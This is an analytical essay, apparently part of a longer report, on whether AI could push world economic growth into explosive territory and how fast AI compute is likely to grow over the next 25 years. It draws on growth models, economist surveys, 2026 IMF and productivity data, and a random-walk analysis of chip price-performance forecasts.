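According to Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, annual growth in world output first passed 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. At those rates, output doubles in about 2,300, 230 and 23 years. The first tenfold rise in the growth rate took more than 6,000 years and the next took about 500.

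Growth rates in the leading economies stopped rising after 1900. World growth kept rising for longer but has since slowed. Vinding points out that it was about 6% in 1965. Output has doubled three times since then, and growth is now little more than half as fast.

The early figures are very rough, and Davidson thinks growth may have been about constant from 5000 BCE to 1600. In that case, growth rose in one slow step between about 1500 and 1900 instead of accelerating continuously. It could still step up again, but we couldn't use the historical curve to predict when.

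### The loop between output and ideas

The theoretical case for explosive growth starts from the fact that ideas, unlike other inputs, can be used in many places at once. A second factory needs its own machines and workers, but it can use the same designs as the first. Doubling machines and workers therefore doubles output, and doubling the level of technology as well doubles it again.

In Roodman's example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. In the first generation it reinvests enough to double all four inputs, so output rises to 2 × 2 = 4. The economy then has four times as much to reinvest, so each input grows by 4 units instead of 1, from 2 to 6. Output rises to 6 × 6 = 36, a ninefold increase compared with a fourfold increase in the first generation.

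This acceleration happens only if labour grows along with output. For most of history it did, because more food allowed more children to survive, and more people had more ideas. The economist Michael Kremer found some evidence for this in five regions that lost contact with one another about 10,000 years ago: Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. By 1500, their ranking by technology matched their ranking by initial population. Two random rankings of five regions have a 1 in 120 chance of matching exactly. But Eurasia also had more plants and animals that people could domesticate, which alone might explain its lead.

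From about 1880, people in the richest countries had fewer children as their incomes rose. Extra output still made people richer, but it no longer increased the population, so the loop broke. Davidson thinks it about 75% likely that growth in the number of people, and therefore of researchers, explains the steady growth since then. If so, growth should slow this century as population growth falls, unless something replaces the missing people.

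If an AI system could do any job more cheaply than a person, companies could use extra output to build more such systems. More output would again produce more labour, and more labour would produce more ideas.

Ideas are getting harder to find, as they are in the chip industry, but in the models Davidson examined, the restored loop usually overcomes this because the AI research workforce grows faster and faster. The weakest premise is therefore the one about AI. Systems that excel at mathematics and programming but can't install a boiler or look after a toddler wouldn't restore the loop. Davidson concludes that explosive growth would need AI to speed up automation across a very wide range of tasks in production, in research and in putting new technology to use. Even if AI workers could do every job, he says only that the probability of explosive growth would be above one in three.

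### How quickly accelerating growth crosses the range

Roodman's model can be simplified to one equation, in which the growth rate depends on the level of output Y:

g = k × Y^B

Here k is a constant and B measures the strength of the feedback. At B = 0 growth is exponential. At B = 1, doubling output doubles the growth rate. If output grows at rate g, then Y^B grows at B × g, and so does the growth rate itself. The time it takes growth to rise from g₁ to g₂ is therefore:

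time = (1/B) × (1/g₁ − 1/g₂)

This formula uses continuous growth rates, so 3% a year enters as 0.0296. In the historical data, the growth rate has risen by an average of about 40% with each doubling of world output, which corresponds to a B of about 0.5.

| Rise in yearly growth | Years at B = 0.5 | Years at B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% to 5% | 27 | 13 |
| 5% to 10% | 20 | 10 |
| 10% to 20% | 10 | 5 |
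| 20% to 30% | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 30% to 41% | 1.9 | 0.9 |

At the historical strength of feedback, growth would stay below 10% for 47 years, then rise from 10% to 41% in only 15. It would not settle at an intermediate rate such as 15% or 25%.

Growth would also accelerate slowly at first. With B = 0.5 and growth of 3% today, output would rise about 2.5-fold in the next 25 years, an average of 3.8% a year. So even if the old pattern of acceleration returned tomorrow, growth over the period the LessWrong reader had in mind would be only slightly faster than 3%. With B = 1, growth would average 5.5% a year and reach about 12% by the end of the 25 years.

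Roodman's own model has output becoming infinite much earlier, around 2047, because its median path already has growth of about 7% in 2019. The simple equation gives 2048 if it starts from that rate. Actual growth in 2019 was less than half as fast. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the paths Roodman simulated from earlier data, but all four values since 1990 were low compared with the simulations. Vinding takes this as a strong sign that the model doesn't describe the present economy. Under the model, three doublings of output since 1965 should have raised growth from 6% to about 16%, but it fell to 3%.

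Davidson's account predicts a slowdown when higher output no longer leads to more people, so we can't infer from the slowdown what would happen if AI restored that feedback loop. But the slowdown does mean that the historical curve is not a sound basis for dating a growth explosion. Davidson built a version that starts from the growth rates of recent decades and draws future changes at random from past ones. Its median date for growth above 30% is 2093, with a 10% chance by 2036 and a 15% chance that it never happens.

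Davidson also estimated how likely each kind of growth is during the rest of this century. His categories refer to output per person:

| Growth in output per person | Davidson's probability |
|---|---|
| Above 30% for more than 10 years | about 30% |
| Above 5% for more than 20 years, but never explosive | about 8% |
| Average of 1.5% to 5%, with no large increase | about 25% |
| Below 1.5% | about 40% |

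These are rounded judgements that don't add up to exactly 100%, and Davidson writes that on another day he might have put explosive growth at 15% or 60%. Still, his estimates make decades of growth between 5% and 30% by far the least likely outcome. On this view, if AI is good enough to raise growth that far, it will probably raise it further.

### What GATE adds

Epoch AI's GATE model connects this argument to compute. In the model, investment buys chips and pays for research into better hardware and algorithms. Larger training runs produce AI systems that can do more tasks, and the remaining chips run those systems as digital workers. These workers add to output, and part of that output goes into more chips. The model also includes adjustment costs, which make rapid expansion expensive.

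While AI is taking over tasks, the world economy in GATE grows at 2 to 20 times its usual 3%, or 6% to 60% a year. The acceleration takes roughly a decade, and growth rises most steeply towards the end, when few tasks remain. As in the simple equation, the economy therefore passes through the intermediate range without staying there, even though tasks in GATE depend on one another, which creates bottlenecks.

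The bottlenecks are temporary, however, because GATE assumes that enough compute will eventually automate any task. It also assumes that software can replace people completely, without robots or other equipment. With its default settings, the model immediately devotes 20% of world output to AI, nearly $20 trillion a year, whereas actual AI investment in 2026 was close to 1%. Epoch AI calls the 20% figure unrealistic and advises against reading the results as precise predictions. GATE is more useful for showing what follows from full automation than for judging whether or when it will happen.

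### Reasons to expect growth near 3%

Productivity growth fell from 1.4% a year in the 2000s to 1.1% in the 2010s, according to World Bank figures in Búsqueda's *La economía mundial se encamina a un auge impulsado por IA* ("The world economy is heading for an AI-driven boom"). The World Bank expects about 0.8% in the 2020s unless there is a major technological change. Population growth is slowing too, so AI would have to add something just to keep world growth at 3%.

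Vinding argues that many technologies have little room left to improve. Electric motors and pumps already turn about 90% of their energy into useful work, and the best solar panels convert more than 40% of the sunlight that reaches them, so none of them can become ten times as efficient. This is a good argument against expecting every machine to improve like a computer, but these limits don't prevent growth from adding many more workers. Cleaning robots, for example, could add a lot to output with today's motors.

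Vinding's argument about feedback is more relevant. Companies have long used their latest technology to build the next generation. Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who observed in 2010 that Intel designed its chips on computers containing its own earlier chips, yet grew more slowly as it got larger. Vinding writes that if a million times as many programmers suddenly worked on software, shortages of hardware and energy would soon hold them back. The answer from Davidson's side is that Intel still had to hire people, whose supply didn't grow with Intel's output. Vinding and Davidson therefore disagree mainly about whether AI can replace people in the tasks that become bottlenecks.

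Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a position between these two in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, though they see a growing gap between what it can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They argue that changes in people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. A hospital, for example, may have software that reads scans very well and still need years to change its staffing, its legal responsibilities and its doctors' habits. Such slow adoption would delay AI's effect on growth and spread it over more years.

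### When the remaining tasks dominate

Growth in the leading economies hasn't risen since 1900, despite enormous automation. Farming shows why. It was once a very large share of the economy, so better farming meant faster growth. But people who have enough food spend their extra income on other things, and farming is now such a small part of rich economies that even a large improvement in it barely affects total growth.

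Philippe Aghion and two co-authors built a growth model around this pattern in 2017, and Davidson discusses the model at length. Every task in it is essential, so the tasks that are hardest to improve determine how fast the whole economy grows.

In a hypothetical economy, every unit of output requires ten tasks with equal labour costs. AI learns to do nine of them, and the cost of those nine halves every year. The tenth still needs people, who get no better at it. Workers from the other nine tasks move to the tenth, so output per worker rises as the total cost falls.

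| Year | Cost of the nine automated tasks | Cost of the tenth task | Tenth task's share of total cost | Output per worker | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 10% | 1.0 | – |
| 1 | 45 | 10 | 18% | 1.8 | 82% |
| 2 | 22.5 | 10 | 31% | 3.1 | 69% |
| 3 | 11.3 | 10 | 47% | 4.7 | 53% |
| 4 | 5.6 | 10 | 64% | 6.4 | 36% |
| 5 | 2.8 | 10 | 78% | 7.8 | 22% |
| 6 | 1.4 | 10 | 88% | 8.8 | 12% |
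| 7 | 0.7 | 10 | 93% | 9.3 | 7% |
| 8 | 0.4 | 10 | 97% | 9.7 | 3% |

By year 8 the nine tasks are almost free, and making them even cheaper hardly raises output. Output can never rise more than tenfold, however good the AI becomes. Growth is explosive for four years, then falls through the intermediate range over about four more.

A tenfold rise is still a huge change. If the economy otherwise grew by 3% a year, the rise would bring average growth over 25 years to nearly 13% a year, though few individual years would be close to that average. A bottleneck can therefore prevent endless acceleration but still allow a short period of explosive growth.

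The example is too strict in assuming that no one can replace the tenth task. In practice, companies reorganise work to avoid expensive steps, and customers buy more of whatever has become cheap. Some tasks may be hard to replace because people want a human to do them, such as caring for the elderly or playing professional sport. In the model by Aghion and his co-authors, such tasks would eventually take up nearly all spending. Davidson doubts this, because governments and companies competing for power would keep spending heavily on automated industry and weapons.

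### What could hold growth between 5% and 20%

In the same kind of economy, growth stays constant if AI automates the same share of the remaining tasks each year. Suppose again that output would grow by 3% a year without AI and that automated tasks cost almost nothing. The table shows how much automation each growth rate would require.

| Constant growth | Share of remaining tasks automated each year | Tasks still left after 25 years |
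|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9% | 62% |
| 10% | 6.4% | 19% |
| 15% | 10% | 6% |
| 20% | 14% | 2% |
| 30% | 21% | 0.3% |

Average growth of 5%, the lower end of the range, doesn't need anything extraordinary. It would be enough for AI to take over 38% of today's work in 25 years, or about half if growth without AI fell to 2%. Growth of 20% for 25 years would leave people with only 2% of the work, measured by its present cost. An economy that close to full automation could easily move on to explosive growth, or it could fail to automate the last few tasks.

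AI's abilities probably won't advance at the pace needed to keep growth in the intermediate range, but slow adoption could spread out their effect. Suppose AI systems quickly become able to do 80% of all work, and using them everywhere would raise output fivefold. If companies made the change in five years, output would grow by 42% a year, including the usual 3%. If they took thirty years, it would grow by just under 9% a year. The same technology can therefore produce explosive growth or three decades in the intermediate range, depending on how fast organisations change. Slow adoption seems the most plausible way to stay in that range for decades.

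Competition discourages slow adoption of AI, because a company or country that adopts it quickly can take business from slower ones. Davidson points out that a single fast-growing country could eventually raise the growth of world output. But such a country would still need chips, power stations and customers, and it would start as only part of the world economy.

Growth could also stay in the range after full automation, if technology stopped improving. With machines doing all the work, growth depends on how fast the economy can build more machines:

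growth = s × A − δ

In this formula, s is the share of output that people reinvest, A is the yearly output from each dollar's worth of machines, and δ is the share of machines that wear out each year. If people reinvest a quarter of output and 10% of machines wear out each year, growth of 5% requires 60 cents of yearly output from each dollar of machines, and growth of 20% requires $1.20. Today the economy produces roughly 30 cents of yearly output per dollar of capital, and it needs human workers to do so. Full automation could produce steady growth of about 10% if machines became a few times more productive and then reached a limit. Growth would keep rising for as long as machines kept getting more productive.

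Energy would eventually limit growth near the top of the range. Vinding cites a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy in which energy use grows by 2.3% a year, or tenfold every century. In less than 350 years, energy use would be about 3,000 times as high as at the start, and supplying it with solar power would require covering all of Earth's land with panels. At 20% a year, energy use would rise that much in 44 years. The economy could grow for longer by using less energy per unit of output, but 20% growth could not last for many decades on Earth.

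### What economists expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues report the largest recent survey on the subject in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). Between October 2025 and February 2026 they questioned 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 forecasters with outstanding records and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year. Official and private forecasts are usually about 2.0% for the medium term and 1.7% for the long term.

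The survey also included a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work by 2030. Experts expected growth of around 4% in that scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey (2026) gives the economists' median as 3.5% in 2050, with an 80% range of 1% to 7%. They put the probability of rapid progress at 14% and of more moderate progress at 47%.

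These forecasts are for the United States, which is growing about one percentage point more slowly than the world. If that gap stayed the same, 3.5% growth in the US would mean about 4.5% for the world, still near the bottom of the range.

Economists' forecasts for the rapid scenario look low given what the scenario describes. Growth of 3.5% instead of 2.5% would make the US economy 25% larger in 2050. In the bottleneck example, AI would have to take over only a fifth of all work to have that effect, but in the scenario AI can do most work by 2030. People leaving the workforce explains part of the gap. The economists expected only 55% of adults to be working or looking for work by 2050, down from about 62%. Explaining the rest requires very slow adoption or a few tasks that are very hard to automate.

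The economists expected this partly because electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and because power stations and data centres take years to build. Some also expected ageing populations and trade wars to cancel part of the gain. Several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has. This last reason is weaker than it sounds because, as Davidson observes, 3% growth had no precedent in 1750 either.

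Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree more about what very capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it will arrive. Published estimates of AI's effect on productivity growth vary widely. Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add only about 0.07 percentage points a year in the near term, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.5 to 1.3 points. Anton Korinek has modelled an economy with human-level AI in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year. The first two estimates would leave world growth below 5%, while Korinek's would put it near the top of the range or above it.

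Newer surveys are more optimistic but less specific. Búsqueda reports that 54% of the 94 economists in a Financial Times survey expected AI to bring large gains to many or nearly all G20 countries over the next decade. According to the Tribune's *AI adoption set to accelerate* (2026), 69% of the chief economists surveyed by the World Economic Forum expected meaningful productivity gains within a year. Neither report gives a growth rate, and an economist could call an extra half a percentage point of growth large or meaningful.

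### Output and productivity in 2026

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). The IMF credits AI investment with offsetting much of the damage from war in the Middle East, which has kept oil above $100 a barrel. It forecasts 2.3% growth for the United States in both years. American companies import much of their AI equipment, so part of their spending raises output in other countries.

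One of those countries, Taiwan, the home of TSMC, has already reached the intermediate range. The IMF forecasts that its economy will grow 10.7% in 2026, according to Mint's *IMF raises India's growth forecast for FY27 and FY28* (2026). But Taiwan is growing this fast by selling chips to the rest of the world, which the world as a whole can't do. The IMF also warns that companies are investing in AI before it has raised productivity widely. If the results disappoint, companies could cut that investment sharply.

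American productivity has improved, but it isn't clear how much AI has contributed. Output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures vary a lot, and the rise over the full year was 2.1%. Since the end of 2019, productivity has grown by 2.2% a year, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. AI can't explain the whole improvement, because ChatGPT wasn't released until late 2022.

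Productivity growth also hasn't sped up as AI has improved. Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) ("Wage-related inflationary pressure is easing in the US") gives revised figures of 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025. The data would look much the same whether AI had so far added a few tenths of a percentage point to growth or nothing.

Workers' share of business output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947. We would expect the share to fall if machines were starting to replace labour, and a falling share is one of the signs that the economist William Nordhaus proposed watching for. The fall could also reflect higher profit margins.

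If world output kept growing at the 3.4% a year that the IMF forecasts for 2027, the LessWrong reader's claim would be correct, but the difference from 3% growth would be small. After 25 years, output would be 2.3 times as large, compared with 2.1 times at 3%.

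## Published forecasts and the size of their errors

Most published forecasts of AI compute stop at 2030 or earlier, and those put growth far above the Moore's law rate. They don't contradict the claim that growth will be slower than Moore's law over 25 years, because they cover only the first few years. Most forecasts that extend into the 2030s end up close to the Moore's law rate, some just below it and some above.

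### What the forecasts assume

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" extends furthest into the future. Cotra estimated when someone could afford to train a transformative AI system, basing the compute required on comparisons with the human brain. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, a later series of forum posts, she expected compute per dollar to double every 2.5 years (32% annual growth), then level off by 2100 after a millionfold gain. She thought spending on one training run could rise to 1% of the largest country's GDP, with that GDP growing by about 3% a year.

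Once spending reaches that cap, affordable compute grows by about 36% a year (1.32 × 1.03), within the intermediate range. The rate then falls as hardware progress slows. A millionfold gain over 80 years averages only 19% a year.

Cotra also explained how hardware price-performance might improve 144-fold over roughly the next 20 years, or 28% a year. Better transistors would contribute a factor of 3 and chips designed for deep learning a factor of 6. The remaining factor of 8 would come from lower prices, because companies that redesign their chips less often can spread research costs over longer production runs. On this argument, hardware first gets better and then gets cheaper, so price-performance would keep improving for a while even if chip design stalled.

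Forecasts from 2025 and 2026 mostly cover a shorter period and predict faster growth. Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), written for the scenario AI 2027, projects that installed compute will grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. Chip efficiency contributes 1.35-fold growth a year and chip production 1.65-fold. Dean expected a wafer shortage to slow production growth to about 1.25-fold a year after 2027. If efficiency kept improving at the same pace, new compute would still grow by 69% a year.

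Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, commissioned by Google DeepMind, projects that until 2030 installed compute will grow 2.3-fold a year and training compute 4- to 5-fold a year. The two rates can differ for a while because a frontier training run uses only about 2.5% of installed capacity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites forecasts that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 without running into hard limits, and about 3,000-fold if the present trend continues. Over five years, these totals would equal growth of about 2.6-fold and 5-fold a year, respectively.

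*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, extends past trends for another decade. Hardware performance per dollar improves 1.5-fold a year and investment grows 2.5-fold, so physical compute grows 3.75-fold a year. The paper presents this as a supposition, not a prediction. It also considers a case in which investment stops growing and compute grows by 50% a year, which is still faster than Moore's law.

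The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, whose simulations run past 2050, assumes that the leading AI project's compute will grow more slowly than the 3.4-fold a year assumed in AI 2027. Slower growth in compute and in the leading project's staff together delay the full automation of coding by about a year in the model.

Two less established projections also extend beyond 2030. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) has scenarios to 2035 in which training compute grows 3.5-fold or 4.2-fold a year. In *AI Economy Timelines*, an anonymous modelling project, total usable AI compute grows by about 46% a year to 2040.

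| Forecast | What grows | Years covered | Growth per year | Compared with 3–41% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra (2020), spending at its cap | compute affordable for one training run | to 2100 | 36%, then falling | inside |
| Dean | installed compute | 2025–2027 | 125% | above |
| Dean, after wafers run short | new compute | after 2027 | 69% | above |
| Epoch AI | installed compute | to 2030 | 130% | above |
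| Epoch AI | training compute | to 2030 | 300–400% | above |
| AI Futures Project | leading project's compute | past 2050 | slower than AI 2027's 240% | no single rate |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | training compute | to 2030 | 160–400% | above |
| Genewein and colleagues | physical compute | a further decade | 275% | above |
| Genewein and colleagues, flat investment | physical compute | a further decade | 50% | above |
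| Sharma | training compute | to 2035 | 250–320% | above |
| *AI Economy Timelines* | total usable compute | to 2040 | 46% | just above |

The forecasts in which investment or supply slows down are close together: Cotra gives 36%, Nesov 40% after 2028, Europe 2031 45% for new compute in 2031, *AI Economy Timelines* 46%, and Genewein and colleagues 50%. But they are not independent, because most of them assume that hardware will keep improving at 30% to 50% a year and that spending or chip production will grow much more slowly than today. If the hardware assumption is wrong, the forecasts that share it will all be wrong in the same direction.

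### From slower compute to later capabilities

A slowdown in compute would probably delay improvements in AI capabilities. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the delay using the "time horizon", a measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR. An AI agent's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

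In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithms follow the same semi-endogenous equation as chip technology, with the compute used for experiments in place of researchers. In the long run, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is therefore proportional to that of experimental compute. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of research compute, the result is simple:

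growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

Here c is a constant estimated from past data, and both growth rates are continuous. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons had grown at nearly the same rate, so c is close to 1. If compute slowed to the Moore's law rate, the time horizon would then double about every two years. Going from week-long to month-long tasks takes about two doublings, which would take four years at that rate, compared with 14 months at the earlier pace.

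Whitfill and colleagues base their projection on OpenAI's own spending forecasts, under which compute follows its past trend until about 2028 and then slows. They assume that compute keeps growing at the 2029–2030 rate after 2030. Their model projects that AI systems will reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% reliability seven years later than on trend. The delay is longer at 80% because that milestone was already further away, so more of the progress towards it has to happen after the slowdown.

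As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes. Models within each family share algorithms but differ in training compute. On logarithmic scales, a single slope relating compute to time horizon explained 91% of the variation left after accounting for model family and benchmark. The relationship flattened somewhat for the largest models. Two families are limited evidence, and Whitfill and colleagues don't treat the result as decisive.

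The delay depends most on the assumption that experiments, not researchers, limit algorithmic progress. If AI systems could improve algorithms quickly without more compute, slower chip growth would matter much less. The dates may also be based on too slow a trend. The AI Futures Project notes a more recent doubling time of about four months, which would make both the trend date and the delayed date earlier.

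### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2022, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, predicted that growth in training compute would soon slow because training was expensive, AI chips were scarce, and very large models caused data congestion between processors. It wrote that the slowdown "may have already begun". CSET was almost certain that developers could not solve all three problems well enough to maintain the previous decade's growth rate.

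CSET estimated that training compute grew 600,000-fold between a well-known model of 2012 and one of the largest of 2020, or about 5.3-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* found growth of 4- to 5-fold a year up to May 2024, and about fivefold a year for frontier language models from mid-2020. CSET had identified real obstacles to continued growth but underestimated how much companies would spend to overcome them.

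CSET's forecast was more reasonable than it now looks, because it followed a real lull in growth. The largest training runs grew 300,000-fold from 2012 to 2018, doubling every 3.5 months. CSET put the rise by 2020 at 600,000-fold, so the size of the largest run only about doubled between 2018 and 2020.

During the earlier boom, compute for the largest training runs doubled every 3.5 months, or grew nearly 11-fold a year. Extending that growth from 2018 to 2024 would have overestimated the largest training run roughly a thousandfold. Epoch AI points out that extending the trend as it stood in 2020 would have predicted the largest run of 2024 fairly accurately. That is evidence for trend extrapolation, but Epoch AI made the comparison afterwards, when it was clear which trend had lasted.

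Another prediction of a slowdown was based on spending. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes a 2018 estimate by Carey that the trend at the time, a doubling every 3.5 months, could last another 3.5 to 10 years before a single project cost 1% of US GDP. The trend ended sooner, but not because of the spending limit. OpenAI's Abilene site cost $31.2 billion, about 0.1% of US GDP.

More recently, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicted that compute growth would probably soon slow from its pace since 2020. No clear slowdown has appeared yet. It is too early to call the forecast wrong, but it becomes less useful with each year of fast growth.

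Dean's forecast was specific enough to check against Epoch AI's later estimates:

| | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Installed compute, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 18 million | about 20 million |
| Power needed by AI chips, end of 2025 | 15 gigawatts | about 30 gigawatts |
| AI data-centre spending, 2026 | $600 billion | nearly $1 trillion |
| Cost per H100-equivalent, 2026 | $20,000 | about $31,000 (Abilene) |

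Dean's forecast of total compute was only about 10% too low, but the industry used twice as much power as he expected and is spending far more money. Nesov's forecast for Abilene was also nearly right about compute but too low on cost. In both cases, higher spending made up for hardware that was more expensive than expected. This matters for long-run forecasts because once spending levels off, it can no longer offset an overestimate of hardware progress.

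Dean also thought that a shortage of wafers was very unlikely to limit AI chip production before 2028. A shortage was already limiting production by 2026, but the forecast of total compute for 2025 was still nearly right, only slightly too low.

Cotra's assumption that compute per dollar doubles every 2.5 years has held up well so far. It matches Epoch AI's estimate for the period since the early 2010s, even though she considered it probably the least informed part of her model. But the AI Futures Project reports that both compute and algorithms have improved faster than Tom Davidson expected in his Full Takeoff Model, which built on Cotra's approach. Updating Davidson's model with newer data moves its median date for artificial general intelligence from 2040 to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

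These misses are a good reason to distrust forecasts of an immediate slowdown, but they are weaker evidence about the next 25 years because most of the predictions covered the same boom. A single surprise, such as unexpectedly strong demand for AI, could explain several misses.

### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured the errors of one simple forecasting method using yearly cost records for 53 improving technologies, including transistors, solar panels and industrial chemicals. At each possible date in the past, they forecast later costs using only the data available at that date, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This gave more than 6,000 forecasts, reaching up to 20 years ahead.

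They treat a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

- y(t) is the natural logarithm of the cost in year t. For price-performance the sign is reversed, so that improvement is a rise.
- μ is the drift, or average yearly change in y.
- n(t) is the random shock in year t.
- K is the volatility, the typical size (standard deviation) of a yearly change around the drift.
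- m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift.
- τ is the forecast horizon in years.

In an ordinary trend line, a lucky year is followed by a return to the line. In a random walk, the gain from a lucky year is permanent, and later progress starts from the new level. If the shocks are independent, the variance of the forecast error is:

variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The first term, τ, comes from future shocks, which accumulate over the forecast period. The second, τ²/m, comes from misjudging the drift, because a mistake in the yearly rate recurs every year. This term grows with the square of the horizon and shrinks as the record gets longer.

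A short record makes forecasts unreliable because the estimated drift depends only on the first and last points. Suppose that price-performance in the last year is 28% above its usual path, or 0.25 in natural logarithms. With five years of data, this raises the estimated drift by 0.05 a year and makes the 25-year forecast 3.5 times too high. With 15 years of data, the forecast would be 1.5 times too high.

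Real errors were larger than this formula predicts, with the average squared error about twice as high. Farmer and Lafond found that they could match the errors by letting good and bad years cluster. In the new formula, θ measures how much of one year's shock carries over into the next:

variance = K² × [(1 + 2θ(m−1)/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²)

A value of θ = 0.63 fitted the errors well across horizons of up to 20 years.

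### Twenty-five years of chip price-performance

Applying the method to AI chips requires a drift, a volatility and a record length. Price-performance rose 40% a year between the first and last quarters of Epoch AI's study of chip purchases, which is also near the middle of most published estimates. This gives a drift of ln 1.4, or 0.336.

The volatility is harder to estimate from so few years. Farmer and Lafond found a K of 0.24 for transistors, 0.32 for hard disks and 0.38 for computer memory. They also found that faster-improving technologies are more volatile, and their fitted curves give 0.23 to 0.28 for a technology improving by 40% a year. A K of 0.25 is therefore reasonable.

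With 15 years of data, roughly the period since the early 2010s, the calculation for τ = 25 is:

1. τ + τ²/m = 25 + 41.7 = 66.7
2. The term in square brackets is 2.573 × 66.7 − 1.26 = 170.3.
3. Dividing by 1 + θ², or 1.397, gives 121.9, and the square root of that is 11.0.
4. Multiplying by K gives a standard error of 2.76.

The central forecast is 25 × 0.336 = 8.41 in logarithms, a 4,500-fold gain. A 90% interval extends 1.76 standard errors either side (using Student's t-distribution, which allows for the short record), so it runs from 3.55 to 13.27. That is a gain of between 35-fold and 580,000-fold. Other record lengths give:

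| Years of data | 90% interval for the 25-year gain | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9-fold to 23 million-fold | −1% to 97% |
| 15 | 35-fold to 580,000-fold | 15% to 70% |
| 40 | 116-fold to 170,000-fold | 21% to 62% |
| Drift known exactly | 270-fold to 75,000-fold | 25% to 57% |

Five years of data are almost no help in predicting the next 25. Even if we knew the past drift exactly, the forecast would still span more than 30 percentage points a year, because nobody can know the future shocks.

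Epoch AI's much narrower interval, 36% to 66% a year, describes how fast price-performance rose between 2023 and 2025, based on less than three years of purchases. Anyone who uses it as an interval for the average rate up to 2051 will be far too confident.

If spending grows by 3% a year, the 15-year record implies that new compute will grow by 19% to 75% a year, with about a 43% chance that growth averages less than the Moore's law rate. So past price trends alone aren't enough to predict whether compute will grow faster or slower than Moore's law.

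The true uncertainty could be larger or smaller than these figures, because the formula is only approximate for very short records and 25 years is longer than any horizon Farmer and Lafond tested. At their longest horizons, progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though few technologies had records long enough to check.

Changing the forecasting method would probably not help much. The main alternative is Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one method made a large error, the other usually made a similar error in the same direction. But if chip sales stopped growing, cumulative production would take longer and longer to double, so Wright's law would predict slower progress, while a forecast based only on time would not change.

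### When the trend itself changes

A random walk has constant drift, but the drift of a real trend sometimes changes permanently. The AI Futures Project uses a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long as it already has. By that rule, the trend in the price-performance of AI chips, measured since the early 2010s, would last until about 2040, and the boom in new compute that began in 2023 would last until about 2030. Both would end within the next 25 years.

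The date of a slowdown is hard to predict even when its cause is known. Developers have increased training compute partly by running their chips for longer, which they can't do indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that growth could fall from 4.8-fold to 3.2-fold a year once training runs last a year. It estimates that this will happen around March 2029, with a 90% interval from February 2028 to November 2030. But Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* cites reports that training runs have already levelled off at about two months. If so, this source of growth may have run out years earlier than forecast.

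Suppose there is a 40% chance that chip price-performance improves by 40% a year for ten more years and then by only 10%. On that path the central gain is about 120-fold, or 21% a year, instead of 4,500-fold. Combining the two paths, with the same random errors around each, changes the forecast as follows:

| | No break | 40% chance of a break |
|---|---|---|
| Median growth per year | 40% | 32% |
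| 90% interval | 15% to 70% | 5% to 65% |
| Chance that new compute grows more slowly than Moore's law, if spending grows 3% a year | 43% | 60% |

Allowing for a break widens the interval mostly at the bottom and makes growth below the Moore's law rate more likely than not. The 40% is an assumption, and the calculation partly counts breaks twice, since the errors Farmer and Lafond measured already include some. A break could also raise the drift, for example if AI systems took over much of chip research, and the top of the interval would then move up instead.

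The method would give absurd results if applied directly to new compute. Growth of 2.5-fold a year for 25 years is a nine-billion-fold increase, and with price-performance improving 1.4-fold a year, spending would have to rise about two-million-fold. A random walk has no upper limit, so it suits price-performance, which is still far from its physical limits, but not spending, which can't exceed the size of the economy.

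## Observations that would tell the possible growth paths apart

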